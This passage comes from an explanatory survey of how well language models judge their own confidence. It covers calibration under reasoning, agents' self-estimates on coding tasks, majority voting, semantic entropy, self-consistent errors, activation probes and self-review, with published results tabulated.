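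We can't tell from a wrong guess in this test how confident the model was in its own answer. If Gemini writes "very high" where the scientists wrote "medium", it has overestimated the strength of the evidence for a statement about the climate, but it may have been 90% or only 30% sure of that guess. The average also doesn't measure ranking, so the result doesn't contradict the higher AUROCs that Yoon and colleagues found.

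One of the two studies compared reasoning models with other models, while the other varied how much reasoning a single such model could do. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning in nine newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It asked for 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

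| Study | What changed | Confidence in what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning model or non-reasoning model | The model's own answer | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Yoon and colleagues | Forced extra reasoning | The model's own answer | No reliable gain |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking budget of one model | Scientists' statements | More overestimation up to a few hundred tokens |
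| Hobor and colleagues | Low, medium or high effort | The model's own estimates | No consistent change |

The results suggest that a model trained to reason usually gives more useful confidence on short questions, but that making the same model reason for longer does not reliably improve it further. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that extra reasoning could do harm by making the text more consistent with itself, which leads the model to report higher confidence even if the answer is wrong.

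Hobor and colleagues found severe overconfidence at every level of effort. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with rates of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More effort widened the intervals somewhat, but not enough to improve these rates significantly.

The researchers could largely repair the intervals afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. It uses questions with known answers to calculate how many interval widths separate each estimate from the truth, then finds a multiple $q$ that covers about 95% of those errors. A new estimate $\hat{y}$ with an original interval of width $w$ gets the interval

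$$[\hat{y} - q\,w,\ \hat{y} + q\,w]$$

If a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, and $q$ is 2.5, the corrected interval runs from 10% to 30%. After this correction, coverage was close to 95% in most cases. The method needs known answers to similar questions, though, and the wider intervals may be too vague to be useful.

### Phrases in the chain of thought

Confidence may also depend on how the reasoning is worded. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine open models reason through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, then used regression to find phrases of one to five words that were associated with higher or lower confidence.

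Surprisingly, in a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" went with higher confidence, while "double check" and "make mistake" went with lower confidence. In the version based on Llama, "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence and "calculate" with lower. These are correlations, and some of the words may only reflect the type of question. "Calculate", for example, is more common in arithmetic, where a model may be less confident for other reasons.

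To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. The ECE fell in seven of the nine models. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered the ECE in five of the nine, which is hard to explain if the phrases cause the problem. Ozaki and colleagues write in the abstract that avoiding the phrases did not reduce performance, but the accuracy of the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would give. Its ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.08 only because the model had become both inaccurate and unsure.

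Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit the chains of thought. When they removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning of a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1, its stated confidence became too high. On TriviaQA, the ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.11, although AUROC also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84. Hedges therefore seem to lower the confidence a model states, even if they sometimes occur alongside a higher probability for the chosen option.

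Removing the passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked did more harm, raising the ECE to 0.16 and lowering AUROC to 0.73. Exploring alternatives and backtracking thus seem to matter more than using words like "maybe".

### One number for a long answer

Suppose a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. Multiplying these chances, as in the previous section's simple model, gives about a 60% chance that all ten are right. The chance that at least nine are right is 91%, and on average 95% of the claims will be right. If a user asks a well-calibrated model how sure it is of the biography, it could therefore reply "60%", "91%" or "95%", depending on whether it takes the question to be about all the claims, at least nine of them, or a typical one. If it replies "95%" and the user takes this as the chance that the biography contains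 no errors, the user will be overconfident by 35 percentage points.

The calculation also depends on how the errors are related. If all ten claims rest on the same source and are right or wrong together, the chance that the whole biography is right is 95%. If no two errors occur together, it is only 50%, because the ten 5% risks add up. So even if the confidence in each claim is perfectly calibrated, the chance that the whole answer is right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

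In a derivation, the chance that each step is right usually depends on the steps before it. Multiplying the confidences for each step therefore gives the chance that every step is right only if each confidence is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps are right. Token probabilities multiply in the same way to give the probability of a whole answer. For the five-step catering estimate in the first section, 90% confidence in each step, given that the earlier ones are right, gives 59% for the total.

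One could get a confidence for each part of an answer by splitting it into claims or steps and using P(True) or a percentage for each. But models that rate several incompatible options as likely when shown them one at a time, as in the MMLU results, may also rate nearly every claim in a biography as likely. An ownership effect could make this worse, since the model wrote the claims. Lacombe and colleagues leave confidence in longer, free-form answers to future work.

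Yoon and colleagues interrupted the chain of thought at many points and each time measured the model's confidence in its final answer, not in the individual step. In one example, the answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout. Confidence rose with the mention that he had created the council of 500, fell with the discussion of Pericles, and rose again with the rejection of Pericles. A sudden fall might show a reader where a reason for doubt came up, but it doesn't show that the step at that point is wrong.

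### Agents that estimate their own success

In software tasks, "right" is unambiguous because it means that the finished work passes automated tests. An agent's estimate of its success therefore applies to the whole task, however many steps it takes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 500 programming tasks, asking each agent to estimate its chance of success every time it used a tool. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agent learned more about the task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, was significantly higher at the end than after the first step for only four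 of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others, so their advantage on short questions may not carry over to long tasks.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts, one after another, for small programming tasks. A model earned one dollar if it succeeded, lost one dollar if it failed, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and told it the result of every attempt. All the models kept estimating their chance of success at above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. A model can therefore act more cautiously than its stated confidence suggests.

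Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which often require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished patch. It could not run the code. In another version, the researchers told this agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

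| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

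Every average estimate in the table is far too high. Seeing the patch did not help the agents pick out the failures. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, though with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the agent more confident. In one example, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the task required an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a neat patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

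Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The fall was not a useful warning, because it was slightly larger in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed. This drop in confidence seems to conflict with the growing overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet models. In their experiment the agent rated its own work in progress, while here a second agent rated it. If agents are more confident in their own work, that would produce a difference in this direction, but the models and tasks also differed.

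Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic, at more than twice the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on successful and failed patches, so it didn't help predict which would fail. Kaddour and colleagues got this model's ECE down to 0.01, from 0.30, by adjusting its ordinary estimates to match past results. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, which suggests it found some real faults. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant.

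Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that they were right. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those. When they looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

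## Can repeated samples or internal activations reveal an error?

Since a model can state high confidence in a wrong answer, researchers have looked for signs of error that don't rely on asking the model how sure it is. One sign is disagreement between repeated answers. If a model answers the same question ten times and the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Another sign may lie in the model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its network for each token.

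### Majority voting

In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, a model works through the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A program then compares only the final answers and returns the most common one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

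Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. Suppose a model gets the catering estimate from the first section right in 30% of attempts, and no wrong total appears in more than 10%. A vote over many attempts will almost always return the right total. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake and reach 2,024 euros, the vote will almost always return that total, much as voting failed on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping.

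Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting among repeated samples makes a right answer less likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama. Yet on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. Average accuracy still rose because the losses were spread over many questions, while a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points. Voting is therefore still the better way to get the most right answers overall, unless the user can tell in advance which questions to leave out. Bahuguna tried two rules for identifying those questions that needed little computation, and neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared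 with always voting.

Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

A single sample also gives little indication that other samples have different answers. When the answer in one of Qwen's samples differed from the most common answer, its option letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. As in the previous section's multiple-choice tests, reasoning before the answer inflates the token probability.

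Voting has fewer errors to correct when the model is stronger. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question on the US law school entrance exam. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 97.4% with or without voting, because they repeated the same wrong answer in all five samples for each question they missed. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%. The study calls this gain negligible, but it is a large reduction in errors, since voting corrected 18 of about 28 and introduced none.

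### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, but in ordinary text, different words can give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a three-step method for dealing with this.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that whenever one is true the other must be too. Another language model judges this, with the question in view.
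3. Compute the entropy over the groups. If group $c$ has share $p_c$ of the answers, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers about the target of a drug fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning. The three terms are 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 and 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32, so the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30, the highest value for ten samples.

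This version only counts answers, so anyone who can query a model can use it. The main version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

They tested semantic entropy on six models, all now several generations old, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The test questions included trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and simple mathematical word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning had an AUROC of 0.69, and P(True), the method from the previous section that asks the model whether an answer is true, had 0.70.

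The grouping step can go wrong. When LLaMA 2 was asked when a broadcaster's digital service launched, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put the two dates in separate groups and reported high entropy, though both were correct.

Repeated samples are harder to compare when answers are long, because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of their life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 claims, and labelled each claim true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the biography, and the researchers computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions identified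 false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true.

Repeated sampling quickly becomes computationally expensive. For a short question, generating ten samples takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the samples then need between 9 and 45 comparisons of meaning, each in both directions. If a model writes two questions for each of the 150 claims in the biographies, checking them requires 900 extra answers, three per question.

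### Long derivations

Derivations are harder to compare than biographies because two correct derivations may share no steps. ProofCouncil's correct proof for First Proof's Problem 5, for example, used a different approach from the human proof, so a method that treated different steps as disagreement would have cast doubt on it.

Most researchers therefore compare only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several chains of thought, groups their final answers by meaning and computes the semantic entropy of the groups. If the entropy is low, the method accepts the most common answer and one of the chains that led to it.

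Comparing the final answers from repeated samples separates right answers from wrong ones quite well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open models answer 1,171 questions eight times each. Most were competition mathematics, and the rest were multiple-choice questions on science and other subjects. The entropy over the eight final answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model. The entropy of the token probabilities at the answer itself had an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the questions.

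Lucky guesses limit how well any such score can detect errors on multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-12B was right on 39% of the four-option GPQA questions. Assuming that it either knew the answer or guessed at random, Althoubi calculates that about half of its right answers were guesses. Nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so no score could have an AUROC above about 0.74. Agreement reached 0.61, which is a better result against that limit than against the usual maximum of 1.

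Comparing final answers can't reveal a faulty argument for a right answer, like those in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, or show which step is wrong. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests a way to recover some of this information from a single chain. After each step, the model completes the answer five times, and a program calculates the entropy of the five results. If the entropy keeps falling, the chain is converging on one answer. The 73.7% of chains whose entropy kept falling were 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the chains overall, while selecting chains by the entropy at the last step gained only 2.2 points. The method used about 1,500 tokens per question because it needs only short completions, whereas majority voting usually needs 10 to 40 full chains. A rise in entropy shows where the answer became less settled, but the mistake may have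 come earlier.

Proofs are the hardest case because they have no short final answer to compare. Some First Proof questions did ask whether something exists, and comparing conclusions would have given a warning on Question 9, where some runs wrongly claimed that it does not. But when the question states the theorem to prove, every attempt that claims success reaches the same conclusion, whether or not its argument is valid.

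### Mistakes the model makes every time

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to arbitrary errors, which vary between samples. Later work has measured how common repeated errors are.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, sampling should catch a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

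In these tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is around or below chance. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero and 20% of the right answers have some variation, the AUROC can't be higher than 0.4.

The measured rates depend on what each study counts:

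- Among the hallucinations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on general knowledge questions, about 12% were identical in all ten samples, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of GPQA questions in every set of runs that Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined. "Confidently wrong" here means that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right.
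- *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave coding agents 50 tasks several times each. The agent based on GPT-5 failed in a consistent way on 19 tasks and the one based on Llama 4 on 33. On these tasks, an agent's patches were much more alike from run to run than on tasks where its results varied.

The 12% is a share of errors, while the other figures are shares of all questions or tasks, so the figures can't be ranked. Ding's data are also limited because, as Althoubi points out, students on a graduate course submitted the runs independently and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

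Ding found that GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often than a smaller model's, but their agreement was hardly more reliable. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of these. The smaller model's samples agreed that often in 50% of cases, and the majority was wrong in half of these. According to Althoubi's summary, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the order of the options as a control, so some of the agreement seems to come from models favouring certain positions in the list, regardless of the answers' content.

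The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so they might have counted fewer self-consistent errors at 1, the temperature Farquhar and colleagues used. Rewording the question can expose some errors that repeated sampling can't. Kim and colleagues point out that if a model answers correctly under an equivalent wording, it had access to the right answer all along.

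Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Althoubi could compare the two modes without changing anything else about the model. Suppose a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$. The chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

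If four of five wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-32B.

| Questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The smaller Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on all five sets. The effect remained when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, though the 32B model had too few of these on AMC to compare. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but a second sample is more likely to repeat them.

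Giving more weight to samples with higher confidence did not make the vote more accurate. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting or selecting answers, across eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the plain vote in only 1.5% of cases, and was right in 56% of those. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) argues that researchers should count two kinds of change separately: "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one, and "regressions", which do the opposite. A method with 50 rescues and 48 regressions has the same accuracy as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it turns 48 right answers into wrong ones.

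Agreement also becomes weaker evidence if developers train a model to agree with itself. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the share of samples that give an answer as the target for the model's stated confidence, so they need no labelled answers. They warn that without a safeguard, this training can lead every sample to the same wrong answer, with confidence close to 1. To counter this, they take the targets from earlier rounds of training, so that a rise in agreement doesn't immediately feed back into training.

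### Linear probes

As a model processes a token, each layer of its network represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. If the label is "this token is part of an invented name", a sum of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

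Hidden states may contain a signal that helps reveal errors. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to known and unknown names, and a probe may be able to detect something similar even when the model writes a false claim.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They had open models write long, detailed answers about history, science, law and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation. If it could not confirm one, the researchers labeled every token in it as hallucinated. When an item spanned several tokens, they scored it by the highest hallucination probability the probe gave any of them, because the error may be in only one, such as the last digits of a year.

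A stronger version uses LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model itself. Unlike a linear probe, LoRA can change what the model writes, but a penalty kept these changes small. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
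| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy outperformed a probe, the opposite of what Obeso and colleagues found. The amount and kind of training data may explain much of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues trained their probe on 400 examples per dataset, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000, many of them long answers. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long ones, regardless of the number of short examples used.

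The labels are noisy. A human who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates. The same procedure labelled the long answers used for testing, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, and some of its apparent successes may be matches with wrong labels.

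The LoRA probe finds 72% of the invented names and dates in long factual answers when set to wrongly flag 10% of the real ones. In a report with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine of the real ones, so more than half the flags would be false alarms. Checking those 16 flags is much less work than checking all 100 names and dates, but it would miss about three of the invented ones.

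Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score was too high and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, this raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right answers, which they consider too many for practical use.

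Many false claims connect real things in the wrong way. For example, when ChatGPT credited a real paper by Larry Guth with a theorem that isn't in it, there was no invented name to flag. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though their labels sometimes covered whole phrases when no single name was wrong. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores single tokens, but it replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports that this detects hallucinations better.

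### Probes on a chain of thought

The mathematics result in the table is surprising because the probe was trained only on invented names and similar details. However, the probe gives one score to the whole solution and doesn't locate the mistake. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the probe on the same problems.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again. The researchers split each chain of thought at these words and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each part and compare it with the correct one. The probe's input was the hidden state at the end of each part. The probe could be a small neural network, but in many cases a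 linear one did just as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested probes on six open models, five of them trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in most tests, and above 0.9 for the largest Qwen-based model of those five on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high school students. The probes were also mostly well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, though their results include values up to 0.14.

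The signal appears before the model gives its answer. For a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was 79% accurate at the end of a part and only 14 points less accurate a tenth of the way through. The models don't seem to make full use of this signal, because they often keep reasoning after reaching a right answer. Stopping the model as soon as the probe's score was high enough cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

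This suggests that activations can sometimes reveal a confident error that the text doesn't. But the probe scores answers to the whole problem, so in the catering estimate it would score the total of 2,024 euros but not the wrong product in step 2.

### New subjects and other models

Users will ask questions that differ from the ones a probe was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested how this difference affects probes for the Llama-based model, using school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH and AIME) and logic questions (KnowLogic). Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

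| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes trained on school mathematics work well on competition mathematics, and vice versa, but a probe trained on school mathematics is barely better than chance on logic. On AIME, the probe trained on logic ranks answers about as well as one trained on AIME itself (0.80), but its probabilities are far off.

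Althoubi found a similar split when combining six signals from a model's output, including agreement, length and a probe. A combination fitted on one model family usually ranked another family's answers nearly as well as one fitted on that other family, but in one case its ECE was 0.34 rather than 0.10. Someone who sets a threshold such as "show a warning below 70%" would therefore have to recheck it for each new model and type of question.

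Probes are also better than semantic entropy at detecting errors that a model repeats every time, though they detect these less reliably than other errors. The AUROC ranges below come from Tan and colleagues' tests of four models on two sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
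| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and the researchers combined probes on both models. This helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be larger on other tasks. On seven of the 50 coding tasks in *Confident and Wrong*, at least three of the four agents failed consistently.

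When Qwen2.5-72B read the answers of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's own activations. A probe may therefore work more by comparing a claim with what the reading model has learned than by detecting the writing model's uncertainty. Results from Obeso and colleagues support this, since their probes' AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from other models. Errors in text from larger models were harder for all the probes to detect, perhaps because a smaller model has not learned the facts needed to judge that text.

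Attaching a probe to a model requires access to its activations. The developer has this access, and so does anyone with enough computing power if the model's weights are published. Users of a closed model could instead have an open model read its answers and attach the probe to the open model, but they would have to pay to run this second model. Obeso and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well this would work on answers from today's strongest systems.

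### Predictors that use the text of the reasoning

A chain of thought may also contain useful evidence in plain words. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) starts with a rough score for how likely an answer is to be right and uses the reasoning to correct it. A language model reads each chain and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chain expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. Each question defines a group of answers, and prompt topics define further groups.

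A program then finds the group and confidence level with the largest gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers affected. It replaces the score there with the accuracy observed on labelled examples, and repeats this until no group has a large gap. The resulting scores are "multicalibrated", meaning calibrated within every group as well as on average.

Calibrating confidence by topic is not enough, as one example shows. On a set of computer security questions, a predictor calibrated by topic gave Qwen3-8B's answers an average confidence of 76%, and 75% were right. But only 50% were right when the chain of thought considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% when it did not. The predictor had given both groups almost the same confidence. The published percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

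On four sets of multiple-choice and factual questions, adding groups based on reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell from 0.163 to 0.139. Most of the improvement over the original score of 0.359 came from simpler calibration, which needs no information about the reasoning.

The method works without activations, but it needs the full chain of thought and labelled answers to the kind of question users will ask. Predictors did best on the benchmark they were fitted to, though those using reasoning groups transferred fairly well to the other benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues tested hallucinations in one model with 8 billion parameters, on questions with short answers, so we don't know whether the same cues would help with a ten-page derivation.

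Some of these cues may mostly reflect how long the model reasoned. On MATH-500, Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the answers of the same model, Qwen3-8B. Answers with fewer of these words were more likely to be right (AUROC 0.81), but after he removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, because models write more on problems they find hard. It was much weaker on multiple-choice questions, at 0.52 to 0.80, and for most models it transferred to new kinds of questions worse than any other signal he tested. Fedorova and colleagues examine more than hedging words, and mostly use other kinds of questions, so length may not explain their result. Comparing their predictor with one that uses only length would help settle this.

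## Can a model find the faulty step in its own or another model's answer?

Disagreement between samples or a low probe score can be a sign that an answer is wrong, but correcting a long answer also requires finding the mistake. A language model can act as a critic and read the answer to look for it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides the work into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the next. In the catering estimate from the first section, a critic might suspect that 2,024 euros is too low without finding the cause, or identify step 2 as the faulty step and then get 120 × 12 wrong again. It might also reach the right total by solving the whole problem again without noticing the mistake.

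### Reviewing its own answer

Self-review means asking a model to check and revise its own answer without search results, test results or other outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this often failed to improve models' reasoning. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) summarise that finding in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and add that some reported successes had relied on feedback based on the correct answers.

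Self-review can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, therefore measures two rates. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers ($r$) and makes 2% of its right answers wrong ($h$). If it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 14 percentage points. If it starts at 95%, it loses 0.4 points, because it has 19 right answers for every wrong one.

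Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference). Stav and colleagues tested five models, including newer and stronger ones. The table gives examples from both studies, with every figure as a share of all questions.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Corrected | Spoiled |
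|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH reasoning tasks, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
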